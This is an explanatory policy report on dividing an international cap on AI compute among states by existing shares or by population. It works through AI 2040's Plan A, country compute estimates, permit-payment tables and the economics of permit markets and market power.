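# Dividing tradable AI compute quotas among states: existing shares or population

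## What is a tradable compute quota, and who has proposed one?

A tradable compute quota is one state's share of an agreed worldwide limit on AI computing, with the right to sell any part of that share to others. Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems, measured in chips or in operations performed. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of it, and a few factories make nearly all the chips, so governments can find and count compute more easily than software or ideas. For this reason, people who want to slow AI development by international agreement have often focused on limiting compute. Governments that agreed on a total would still have to decide how to divide it. They could do so in proportion to the compute each state already has or to its population, and the two rules give very different shares.

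Little has been written about whether to divide compute quotas by existing shares or by population. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposed tradable allowances for AI companies in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed in July with Plan A, a policy scenario that includes a scheme covering whole states. Neither focuses on how to divide a world total among countries. Most of the theory and nearly all the evidence come from pollution permit trading, arms limitation and the economics of property rights, so much of what follows depends on how well those analogies hold.

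### Terms, and a small example

AI chips differ so much in performance that a simple count of them means little. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. A chip with three times the performance of an H100 counts as three. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the unit to measure AI companies' capacity, and Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) defines it by processing performance. Dean adds that this measure is most directly relevant to training and is a strong but imperfect proxy for running finished models.

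The cap is the agreed limit on total compute for all participating states in a given period, and a state's quota is its share of that cap. A state can divide its quota into permits, tradable units that a company must hold to own, build or use a given amount of compute. Under grandfathering, a term from pollution control, each state receives a quota in proportion to the compute it held on a chosen date. Under population-based shares, the quota is proportional to the state's population. Both rules need a baseline date for counting the chips or the people.

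Suppose two states, Norland and Sorland, agree on a cap of 12 million H100-equivalents for next year. Norland has a quarter of their combined population and four fifths of their chips.

| | Norland | Sorland |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | 100 million | 300 million |
| Compute at the baseline date (H100-equivalents) | 8 million | 2 million |
| Quota under grandfathering | 9.6 million | 2.4 million |
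| Quota under population-based shares | 3 million | 9 million |

Suppose permits trade at $1,000 each per year, and at that price Norland's companies want to run 9 million H100-equivalents and Sorland's want to run 3 million. Under grandfathering, Norland has 0.6 million permits to spare and sells them to Sorland for $600 million a year. Under population-based shares, Norland is 6 million permits short and buys them from Sorland for $6 billion a year. The example assumes that the chips end up in the same places under both rules, though real states might not trade so smoothly. The choice of rule would still change what each state pays or earns, and in this example switching from grandfathering to population-based shares moves $6.6 billion a year from Norland to Sorland.

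A permit would be worth $1,000 a year if one more H100-equivalent cost $2,000 a year in hardware and electricity and brought in $3,000. Without a cap, companies would keep installing chips until the extra revenue fell to the level of the cost. The cap stops them earlier, and the remaining $1,000 becomes the value of the permit. Economists call this value scarcity rent, because it exists only when the cap makes compute scarce. In the example, the rent totals $12 billion a year across the whole cap, and a state that receives quota receives a share of it even if it owns no data centres.

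### What a quota can count

Negotiators would also have to decide whether the quota limits chips held, chips produced per year, or the operations companies perform for a stated purpose, such as training new models.

Limiting how many chips each state holds would require an inventory. Plan A's designers think inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post for a general audience. They expect to find most of the chips in data centres that draw as much power as a whole power plant produces, and to trace the rest through customer records. States would also have to agree on whose chips they are. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so compute can be credited either to its owner or to its user. States could also credit it to the country that hosts the chips, and "existing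 shares" would differ depending on which of the three they chose.

Production is easier to police, because inspectors can check chips as they leave the factory. The difficulty is deciding which country's quota a new chip should count against. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consultancy, that most of the factories are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. If each chip counted against the country that made it, Taiwan would need an enormous quota and Germany hardly any, whatever either of them did with AI. A production quota for AI purposes therefore has to count each chip against the buyer's country. Plan A's customer licensing would supply the necessary records, because the United States and China would tell chipmakers to ship only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check.

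A limit on operations most directly targets the activity that worries people, but it is also the most intrusive, since someone has to know what happens inside the data centre. It also allows different uses of compute to be treated differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, as a domestic measure, companies might have to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A regulator could go further and require more permits for a risky operation than for a harmless one.

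A quota may eventually have to cover consumer chips, which can also do AI work if somebody collects enough of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would not regulate these chips at first. If their production looked likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might bring them under cap-and-trade too, or have manufacturers redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

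### The cap in Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a US non-profit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends badly. Thomas Larsen led the work on the sequel, Plan A, with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They recommend Plan A but do not expect it to happen. Hamamoto reports that the five who gave estimates put its chance between 3 and 15 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it".

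In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, each side sends inspectors to the other, and everyone pauses new training runs while existing models stay in service. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined a group called the Consortium. Research resumes slowly and in public in 2030.

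Compute would keep growing during the deal. Kokotajlo explains in the interview that if the deal broke down after some years, the parties would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they stopped, and AI capabilities would advance faster than if there had been no deal. Plan A's main remedy is to have the parties destroy the newer data centres if the agreement collapses. A cap on compute growth also helps, because there would be less to destroy.

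That ceiling takes effect as robots begin to transform the economy. The Consortium countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, open to much the same monitoring as the data centres, and limit total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year. The United States' cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Industrial demand far exceeds this, so permits become the binding constraint, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

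Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments auctioning these permits to companies. Most of the proceeds go into the Citizen's Dividend, which pays every American adult and gives far smaller sums to people elsewhere. Hamamoto gives the American payment as $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. These figures come from an economic model whose authors call them uncertain, but even as rough magnitudes they show how much money a quota could involve. Eighty million robot permits at $200,000 each come to $16 trillion, about half of what the US economy now produces in a year, and that excludes the compute permits. A dividend of $45,000 for some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion. (Both totals are arithmetic on the scenario's numbers.) If scarcity rents came anywhere near this size, the formula for dividing the cap would determine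 one of the largest transfers that any treaty has arranged.

Accounts of Plan A differ on how much growth the cap allows. The scenario gives a limit of fourfold a year, while Rodriguez and Cox write of nations "capping growth at one doubling per year via compute cap-and-trade". The fourfold figure probably refers to hardware and the doubling to the economy. On Hamamoto's figures, 2,800 H100-equivalents make up 0.001 percent of the world's compute about a year into the deal, which puts the world total near 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, a rise of more than two hundredfold in four or five years, or roughly three- to fourfold a year. Doubling every year would have produced less than 10 billion. The economy, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, which is closer to a doubling. This reconstruction from published figures could be wrong about particular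 years.

When chip production quadruples every year, each year's output is about three times everything produced before it, so the total stock soon quadruples every year too. After three years, the chips that existed at the baseline date make up less than 2 percent of the total. A state with a grandfathered quota would by then get nearly all of its benefit from chips built after that date.

The scenario gives an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032, and AI Futures Project describes the limits on AI progress and robot production as "negotiated by the governments of the world". We can't infer from one country's cap how the negotiators divided the total among countries, or whether they followed a rule at all. We also can't work out the American share from the world total, because the result depends on which month of which year each figure refers to. Sixty billion H100-equivalents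 in 2034 implies, at fourfold annual growth, 15 billion one year earlier and 3.75 billion two years earlier. The American cap would be a third of the first figure and more than the whole of the second.

One of Plan A's principles is that companies and countries behind the frontier should catch up, which is hard to reconcile with any formula that freezes the shares of 2029. The plan also has the two great powers build their new data centres in third countries, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side's hardware is within the other's reach if the deal fails. A quota that counted chips by location would credit China's new compute to Canada, so any version of Plan A with national quotas would presumably have to count by owner.

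Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while the others verify that it does. An auction in the United States can efficiently determine which American companies get permits, but not how many permits the country has to sell. Governments would also have to decide whether a company in one country may use a permit that another country issued. If it may not, each quota is a national ceiling, and permits can be traded only within a country.

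### Allowances for companies, thresholds for everyone

Bornstein and Bedi propose quotas for companies rather than states. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete, not to slow the race to superintelligence. They would cap inference, the running of finished models for customers, but not training, because they fear that a blanket cap would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A governing body would give companies free allowances, measured in units of power, which they could trade or save for later years.

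To set the amounts they pass over grandfathering, which in their definition gives a company its historical level times a factor below one, and choose benchmarking, the commonest method of free allocation in emissions trading:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, the benchmark is the power each operation should need, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies. A company that needs less power per operation than the benchmark has allowances left to sell. Bornstein and Bedi give two reasons for the design. They warn that companies might move abroad if they had to pay for allowances, and call this danger "AI leakage" after the carbon leakage of climate policy. They also argue that it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same number of allowances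 as a young company such as Harvey AI.

Neither reason applies directly to states. Leakage matters less when most countries have joined the same cap, since a company then has few places to go. The argument about OpenAI is against giving unequal companies equal quotas. Among states, it would count against giving Luxembourg the same quota as India, but not against dividing quotas by population.

Their model is a short one. A company performs *x* operations, which lowers the error of its AI by an amount that depends on a constant *k*; each operation costs *a*, and allowances trade at a price *b* per operation. Without the scheme the company's best choice is

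x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

and with the scheme it is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

The second number is smaller because every operation now uses up an allowance that the company could have sold. The formula doesn't include the company's own allocation, which determines only how many allowances the company buys or sells, as in the example of Norland and Sorland.

That result depends on the allocation being a fixed number, but under benchmarking a company that performs more operations has more output and so receives more allowances. If the benchmark formula is put into the model, a company exactly at the benchmark, with an assistance factor of one, receives a new allowance for every one it uses. The price *b* then cancels out, and the company computes as much as it would have with no scheme. A company that beats the benchmark gains by computing more. (This extension is not Bornstein and Bedi's.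 They mention a two-year rolling average for output, which would delay the effect without removing it.) The total is also not a strict cap, since it rises with everybody's output unless the regulator tightens the benchmark fast enough. Among states, the same method would amount to grandfathering with a baseline date that moves forward every year, so a government could get a larger quota by building more computing capacity.

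Many proposals avoid the question of how to divide compute among states by setting a single threshold for everyone. Draft treaties that forbid any training run above a fixed number of operations do this. So does the first year of Plan A, in which all new training stops everywhere and every company that has bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents must declare them. Bornstein and Bedi note that lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have already used counts of operations to decide which models need monitoring. Because a threshold has no shares to divide, a government can accept one without conceding that another government deserves more.

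A threshold does not limit total compute, because any number of data centres can each stay just under it. A uniform rule can also affect countries unequally, because a ban on very large training runs heavily restricts the two or three countries that could carry one out and does not affect the rest. Negotiators can leave that inequality unspoken, whereas a table of national quotas makes it explicit. But limiting the world's total compute, as Plan A aims to do from the early 2030s, requires someone to set those quotas.

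The robot cap illustrates the argument that would follow. Negotiators without a common principle often settle on a focal point (or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling), an outcome that each side expects the other to find obvious. The robot cap has two candidates, which favor different countries. A limit per inhabitant would reduce China's lead if China then had more than about four times as many robots as the United States, since its population is roughly four times as large. A limit based on what each country owned at signing would preserve that lead, and Washington would object. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The United States leads in compute, so each side could end up defending for chips the principle it had just opposed for robots.

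## How much would each country receive under each rule?

The United States would receive about 72 percent of the world's quota under grandfathering and about 4 percent under population-based shares. India would receive about 2 percent under the first rule and 18 percent under the second. The population figures are reliable, but the compute figures could be off by several percentage points, and they depend on which chips count as a country's own.

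### Estimates of existing shares

The most recent figures come from customs records and chip production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026, reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The data run to June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites them. They measure chips delivered, which is close to the chips in service as long as owners have retired few of them.

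In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. This older estimate is still widely cited, but it covered only clusters of AI chips that researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The older and newer estimates count different things, so the drop from 15 to 10 percent is poor evidence that China's share fell.

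Smuggling is probably the largest source of error in the estimate of China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's compute. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the median estimate is about 4 percent of that total and the high one about 9 percent. Some of this traffic shows up as a mismatch in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. If the 10 percent figure misses all the smuggled chips, China's true share is closer to 14 percent.

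The evidence for everyone else is weaker. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 percent, and NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* puts the EU's share slightly lower. For India, a Hindi-language explainer from the news outlet ABP Live gives 1.6 percent without naming a source. That figure is at least plausible, since India has about 3 percent of data-centre capacity of all kinds, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Mint's *The great compute buildout*. The table below rounds it to 2 percent because the estimate is too uncertain to justify a decimal place. The rest of the world's share is the remainder, so it absorbs any errors in the other estimates.

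### The allocation table

The population shares come from United Nations projections for 2026, which put 349 million of the world's 8.3 billion people in the United States. The table divides a cap of 100 units, equal to the world's present compute, so each unit is one percent of it. The table also includes a mixed rule that gives existing shares and population equal weight.

| | Quota under grandfathering | Quota under population-based shares | Quota under an equal mix | Trade needed under population-based shares to keep present use |
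|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | 38.1 | buys 67.8 |
| China | 10 | 17.0 | 13.5 | sells 7.0 |
| European Union | 5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | sells 0.4 |
| India | 2 | 17.8 | 9.9 | sells 15.8 |
| Rest of the world | 11 | 55.6 | 33.3 | sells 44.6 |

One formula generates all three quota columns. A state's quota *q* is

q = K[w s + (1 − w) p]

where *K* is the cap, *s* the state's existing share, *p* its population share and *w* the weight on existing shares. Setting *w* to 1 gives grandfathering, and setting it to 0 gives population-based shares. What the state then pays each year is

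annual payment = permit price × (use − quota)

and a negative payment is income. If a state wants to go on using exactly what it uses now, and the cap equals the present total, its use is *Ks* and the formula becomes

annual payment = permit price × K × (1 − w) × (s − p).

For a given weight on population, a state's payment depends only on the gap between its existing share and its population share. The payment rises in proportion to that weight, and each tenth shifted to population raises the United States' payment by 6.8 units. Under grandfathering, payments start at zero because every state receives a quota equal to its current use, and trade begins only when some states want to grow faster than others.

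Under a population rule, the United States would be the only buyer in the table. It has 17 times the world average of compute per inhabitant and 29 times China's. China would gain, but it would supply only about a tenth of the permits the United States bought, while India would supply nearly a quarter and the rest of the world about two thirds. The EU has about 5 percent of both chips and people, so the choice of rule would make almost no financial difference to it. An error of half a percentage point in its compute share would be enough to turn it from a seller into a buyer.

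"Rest of the world" covers countries in very different positions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have been among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that South Korea and Australia, as well as Italy within the EU, have no publicly known major AI chip concentrations in operation. Grandfathering would give small quotas to rich countries that are late to build, as it would to poor ones.

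### How the date and the unit change the shares

The American share depends heavily on the baseline date, because it has been rising. Banyan Hill reports from Epoch AI's data that the United States took 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Counting only chips delivered by the end of 2024 would give the United States a little over 60 units instead of 72. A later date would probably give it more. If the world's total tripled and the United States kept taking 78 percent of the additions, its share would reach 76 percent.

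Global capacity would triple in about a year at the rate Stanford HAI reports, which is 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales of new compute have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At either rate, a table of existing shares is out of date within about a year.

Dean assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. The two views are hard to reconcile unless China imports or smuggles a large number of chips.

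The choice of unit also matters, mostly for China. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power. Its share of electrical capacity is around 11 percent, according to Dean. If negotiators counted chips, China would hold 18 units but receive 17 under a population rule, so it would be a small buyer rather than a seller.

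The gap arises because many of China's chips are weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of one such chip, the H20, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s. It notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models because of its high memory bandwidth. A treaty that measured chips by processing performance would therefore understate how well H20s run models. This would give China a smaller quota under grandfathering, but would also let it run those chips on fewer permits.

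### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

The table's figures for the United States and China credit compute to the country where the chips ended up. Crediting it to the owner's country would raise the American share. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At that date, before its share rose in early 2026, the United States hosted less than 72 percent of the chips delivered since 2022. These five companies alone therefore owned nearly as much as the whole country hosted. Adding other American owners must bring the American share by ownership above its share by location, although the published figures don't show by how much. Europe's share would fall to the extent that American companies own the data centres there.

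The ownership data have gaps of their own. Epoch AI puts all mainland Chinese customers into a single category and leaves smuggled chips out.

*Who uses the chips* could mean the company that runs them or the customers it serves. Counting by company makes little difference to the American total, because the cloud partners of OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly American too.

Counting compute by who uses it rather than where it is located makes a large difference to China. Chinese companies rent a lot of compute in other countries because US export controls stop them from buying the best chips for use at home. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated in November 2026 that this rented capacity makes up about a fifth of China's compute supply. If the 10 units on Chinese soil are the other four fifths, Chinese companies use 12.5 units in all, including 2.5 abroad.

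That estimate is not firm. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it had put the proportion at more than a third. In an episode about the new American rule on rented compute, published shortly before the estimate of a fifth, it was still using two fifths. China's position under a population rule depends on which of these is right:

| How China's compute is counted | China's present use (units) | Sales under population-based shares (units) |
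|---|---|---|
| By location | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| By user, if a fifth is rented abroad | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| By user, if a third is rented abroad | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| By user, if two fifths is rented abroad | 16.7 | 0.3 |

Under a population rule, China would have almost no permits to sell if the highest estimate of the compute its companies now run is correct, so it would earn hardly any money. The rule would still give China security of supply, because it would hold permits for all the compute its companies now run, including abroad.

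The host countries have the opposite problem. ChinaTalk finds that three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If that proportion holds for all of the 2.5 rented units, Malaysia hosts about 2.35 of them. Its population of some 36 million would earn it 0.4 units under a population rule. If the treaty counted compute by location, Malaysia would need nearly 2 more units to cover its Chinese tenants, even if it reserved none of its quota for Malaysians. It would presumably pass the cost on in the rent, but it would still have to compete for permits on China's behalf. If the treaty counted compute by user, China would have to cover those units itself.

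Counting chips by owner would also change the shares. The American company Oracle has a data centre at Batam, in Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Its chips could count as Indonesian, American or Chinese, depending on whether the rule goes by location, ownership or use. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, roughly as much compute as China's whole rented pool. If Washington had approved the applications, China's share by ownership would have risen sharply, while its share by location would have stayed the same.

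Under grandfathering, the definition determines the size of each state's quota. Under population-based shares, it determines how many permits each state needs but doesn't change the quotas. Negotiators would have to use the same definition for quotas and permit requirements. If they set grandfathered quotas by location and then required permits from users, China would be 2.5 units short on the first day.

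Location is the easiest of the three to check, because inspectors can visit a building. Users are harder to identify. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a client it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk infers that this is ByteDance. Other capacity reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. But a government that controls a company can direct how it uses rented chips, possibly without the host government's knowledge. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Swiss territory hosts one, and that Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They warn that neither kind of link alone establishes government control.

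Counting by the customers' country would change India's share most. India has about 10 percent of ChatGPT's users, according to Mint, but 2 percent of the compute. The number of users is a crude guide, though, because a programmer running AI agents all day uses far more compute than somebody asking for a recipe, and training serves no particular customer. Chips in India also don't necessarily serve Indians. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* reports that India is building compute faster than it can use it. Because the data for the other bases are so incomplete, the rest of the report should use the location figures in the allocation table.

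### The size of the payments

Turning units into money requires a world total and a permit price. If Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is for the end of 2025 and growth has continued at 3.3-fold a year, the total in November 2026 is a little under 50 million. ChinaTalk's model implies a similar total. In that model, the rented Chinese capacity suitable for frontier training is about 1.2 million H100s, and if that is 2.5 percent of the world's compute, the world has 48 million. Both calculations are rough. With a cap of 50 million, one unit equals 500,000 permits. Using the older total of 17.1 million would make every payment below about a third as large.

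Nobody knows what a permit would cost, because that depends on how tight the cap is, but hardware costs give a sense of scale. NDTV cites an AI supercomputer that cost more than $7 billion and has 200,000 chips, or about $35,000 a chip. Spread over five years, that is $7,000 a year. A $1,000 permit would add about a seventh to this annual cost, and a $10,000 permit would more than double it.

Annual payments under population-based shares, in billions of dollars, with a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents:

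| | Permit at $1,000 | Permit at $5,000 | Permit at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States pays | 34 | 170 | 339 |
| China receives | 3.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| European Union receives | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| India receives | 8 | 40 | 79 |
| Rest of the world receives | 22 | 112 | 223 |

For comparison, the rich countries that report their development aid to the OECD gave roughly $210 billion in 2024, before the large cuts of 2025. The United States gave about $63 billion of that. Under a population rule, the American payment for permits would be about half of that $63 billion if a permit cost $1,000. If a permit cost about $6,200, nearly as much as the hardware it covered, the United States alone would pay as much as all the donors together gave in aid.

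The sums look smaller beside what companies already spend on AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put this year's spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. A payment of $170 billion would be a quarter of those American companies' spending and about half a percent of US GDP. Recipients would get modest amounts per person. At $5,000 a permit, India would receive about $27 a year per inhabitant, while the United States would pay nearly $490 per inhabitant.

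The permit price affects the American payment more than errors in the country data do. If the true American share were 60 percent instead of 72, the United States would still pay $140 billion a year at $5,000 a permit. The errors matter a great deal for China. At the same price, its income would range from under $1 billion to about $11 billion if permits follow the user, depending on the estimate of how much compute its companies rent abroad, compared with $17.5 billion if permits follow location.

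Under grandfathering, none of this money changes hands at the start, but the quotas still have a rental value. At $5,000 a permit, the American quota of 72 units would be worth $180 billion a year, and India's 2 units would be worth $5 billion.

Payments would rise as the cap grew. Plan A's figures imply that one year into the deal, the world total would be about 280 million H100-equivalents. If countries' shares of compute were the same as today, the United States would then be 190 million permits short under a population rule, and at $1,000 per permit it would owe $190 billion a year. Hardware would be cheaper per H100-equivalent by then, so $1,000 would no longer be a low price for a permit.

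## Does the first allocation change who uses the compute?

If many buyers and sellers can trade permits freely, the first allocation determines which states pay and which earn, but not where the compute ends up. Economists call this the independence property. When it holds, negotiators can choose between grandfathering and population-based shares for reasons of fairness or politics, because companies will trade the permits to whoever has the best use for them. A badly chosen rule also wastes compute if the property fails. Economists have tested the property on pollution permits but not on compute.

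### Why the quota drops out

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, people will trade a right to whoever values it most, no matter who held it first. John Dales applied the idea to pollution permits in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), and David Montgomery formalized it in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972).

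Carried over to compute, the argument starts with companies that gain V(x) from using x units. Their state has a quota of q, and permits cost p. After trading, the companies and their state together are left with

V(x) − p(x − q) = V(x) − px + pq.

The companies choose x but not q, so the last term, pq, is the same whatever x they choose and can't affect the best choice. They add compute until one more unit is worth no more to them than the permit price, even if they received their permits for free. Since companies in all states face the same price, the next unit of compute ends up equally valuable everywhere, and the price settles where total use equals the cap. The argument requires q to be fixed, so it fails under an output-based formula like Bornstein and Bedi's.

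Suppose the cap is 100 units, and the next unit is worth 120 − x to State A and 60 − x to State B, where x is the number of units that state already uses. Trading leaves A with 80 units and B with 20, the only split at which the next unit is worth the same to both. That value, 40, is also the permit price.

A grandfathering rule might give A 75 permits and B 25. A then buys 5 permits for 200. A population rule might give A 20 and B 80, and A then buys 60 permits for 2,400. A uses 80 units in either case. The compute is worth 6,400 to A and 1,000 to B, a total of 7,400 under both rules. Switching from grandfathering to the population rule moves 2,200 from A to B and changes nothing else.

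### When one side can move the price

A trader large enough to influence the price has a reason to trade too little. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982) models one large firm facing many small ones that take the price as given. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) explains that the large firm in Hahn's model loses its market power only if its allocation exactly equals what it would use in a competitive market. With a larger allocation, it sells too few permits, like a monopolist, and with a smaller one it buys too few, like a monopsonist (the only buyer in a market).

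Now let B's government decide how many permits to sell, while A's companies take the price as given. Under the 20/80 split, if B sells t permits, A uses 20 + t units and the price is 100 − t. Selling one more permit lowers the price of all the others too, so it adds only 100 − 2t to B's revenue. If B kept that permit, it would be worth t − 20 at home. B therefore stops selling when

100 − 2t = t − 20,

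which gives t = 40. B sells 40 permits instead of 60, and the price rises from 40 to 60.

A still pays 2,400 but gets a third fewer permits. B gains 600 and A loses 1,000, so the total is 400 less than the possible 7,400. The loss comes from the 20 permits that B kept, which are worth 20 to 40 each to B but would have been worth 40 to 60 each to A.

| Quotas (A/B) | Who sets the price | Permits A buys | Price | A pays | A uses | Total value |
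|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | neither | 5 | 40 | 200 | 80 | 7,400 |
| 20/80 | neither | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 80 | 7,400 |
| 75/25 | B | 3.3 | 41.7 | 139 | 78.3 | 7,397 |
| 20/80 | B | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 60 | 7,000 |
| 20/80 | A | 40 | 20 | 800 | 60 | 7,000 |

Under the 75/25 split, B has the same power but hardly anything to use it on, and the loss is about 3. In this example the large trader always holds back a third of the trade that efficiency requires, and the loss is the square of the amount held back:

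loss = (G / 3)²

where G is the gap between A's quota and its efficient use. Under the 20/80 split the gap is 12 times as large, so the loss is 144 times as large. It grows this fast because a wider gap makes the trader hold back more permits, and each further permit held back wastes more than the one before, as the values in the two states move apart.

Even the larger loss is about 5 percent of the total value, and is much less than the 2,200 that the choice of rule moves between the two states. The percentage depends on the example's straight-line values, so it is not an estimate for compute.

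On this reasoning, the safer rule is the one whose quotas come closer to how states will eventually use compute. Today's shares are a good guide to next year's use but may be a poor guide to use in 2035. If B catches up, so that its next unit is worth 100 − x, efficient use becomes 60 units in A and 40 in B. Under the 75/25 split, A then has 15 permits to spare and becomes the seller, and the loss is 25 if it sets the price. Under the 20/80 split, with B still selling and setting the price, the loss is 178. Grandfathering still does better, but its advantage has shrunk and would disappear if A's efficient use fell below 47.5 units, halfway between its two possible quotas.

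### Who would have this power over compute?

Under population-based shares, the United States would be the only buyer in the allocation table and would face more than 100 sellers, so it would have more power than any of them.

The last row of the example's table shows what such a buyer could do. If A sets the price and B's companies take it as given, A again trades only 40 permits, but at a price of 20. The waste is the same 400, but A ends up 600 better off and B 1,000 worse off.

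Competition among sellers would weaken their power but not A's. If B split into five equal states that each decided separately how many permits to sell, they would sell about 55 in total, and the loss from seller power would fall from 400 to about 30. The sellers could recover that power by forming a cartel, as oil exporters did. If A sets the price, the number of sellers makes no difference.

Grandfathering could eventually produce the opposite problem. The United States would hold 72 percent of the permits and have few to spare at first. If demand then grew faster in other countries, the United States would control nearly all the permits they wanted to buy. Montero notes that the Kyoto Protocol assigned about a third of the industrialised countries' emission permits to the United States and a fifth to Russia. He considers even those shares large enough to raise the question of market power.

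Montero argues that a government can use this power even if private companies do the trading, because it can coordinate them through domestic policy. It can push the world carbon price down by subsidising clean technology, so that its companies need fewer permits. It can also push the price up by taxing permit exports, and other countries would find it hard to object if it spent the revenue on research. The same methods would work for compute. The United States could tax imported permits, and India could tax exported ones and spend the money on schools.

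It is less clear whether Washington would want to act as a monopsonist. In the example, A saves money this way only by giving up a quarter of its compute. A government that feared falling behind in AI would probably rather overpay. A seller might also keep permits it had no use for, as a reserve. In both cases the government isn't maximising profit, so the usual models predict its behaviour poorly.

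Even without help from their government, the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would be large enough to influence the permit price. They also compete with each other to sell AI services, which gives them a reason to buy permits they don't need. Something similar happened in California in 2000–2001. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008) cites strong evidence that some electricity generators used purchases of pollution permits to raise the price of electricity. The regulator then removed electricity generators from the permit market.

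Having only a few large traders doesn't always lead to waste, though. In one of Montero's examples, two large polluters trade in a market with almost no small ones. Under a standard model, they hardly trade, and reducing pollution costs twice as much as it would if they negotiated a deal. In the two-state example, A and B could agree on 60 permits for a fixed sum and share the 400 that they would otherwise lose. Governments negotiate bulk deals like this for gas and weapons. But the two states would have to agree on the sum, and each would have reason to understate how much it needed the deal.

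### Fees, approvals and extra income

Trading has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, negotiate and pay lawyers, and someone has to check that the permits are valid. *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* (Stavins 1995) shows that, with these costs, the first allocation's effect on who ends up using the permits depends on how the cost of trading one more permit changes with the size of the trade.

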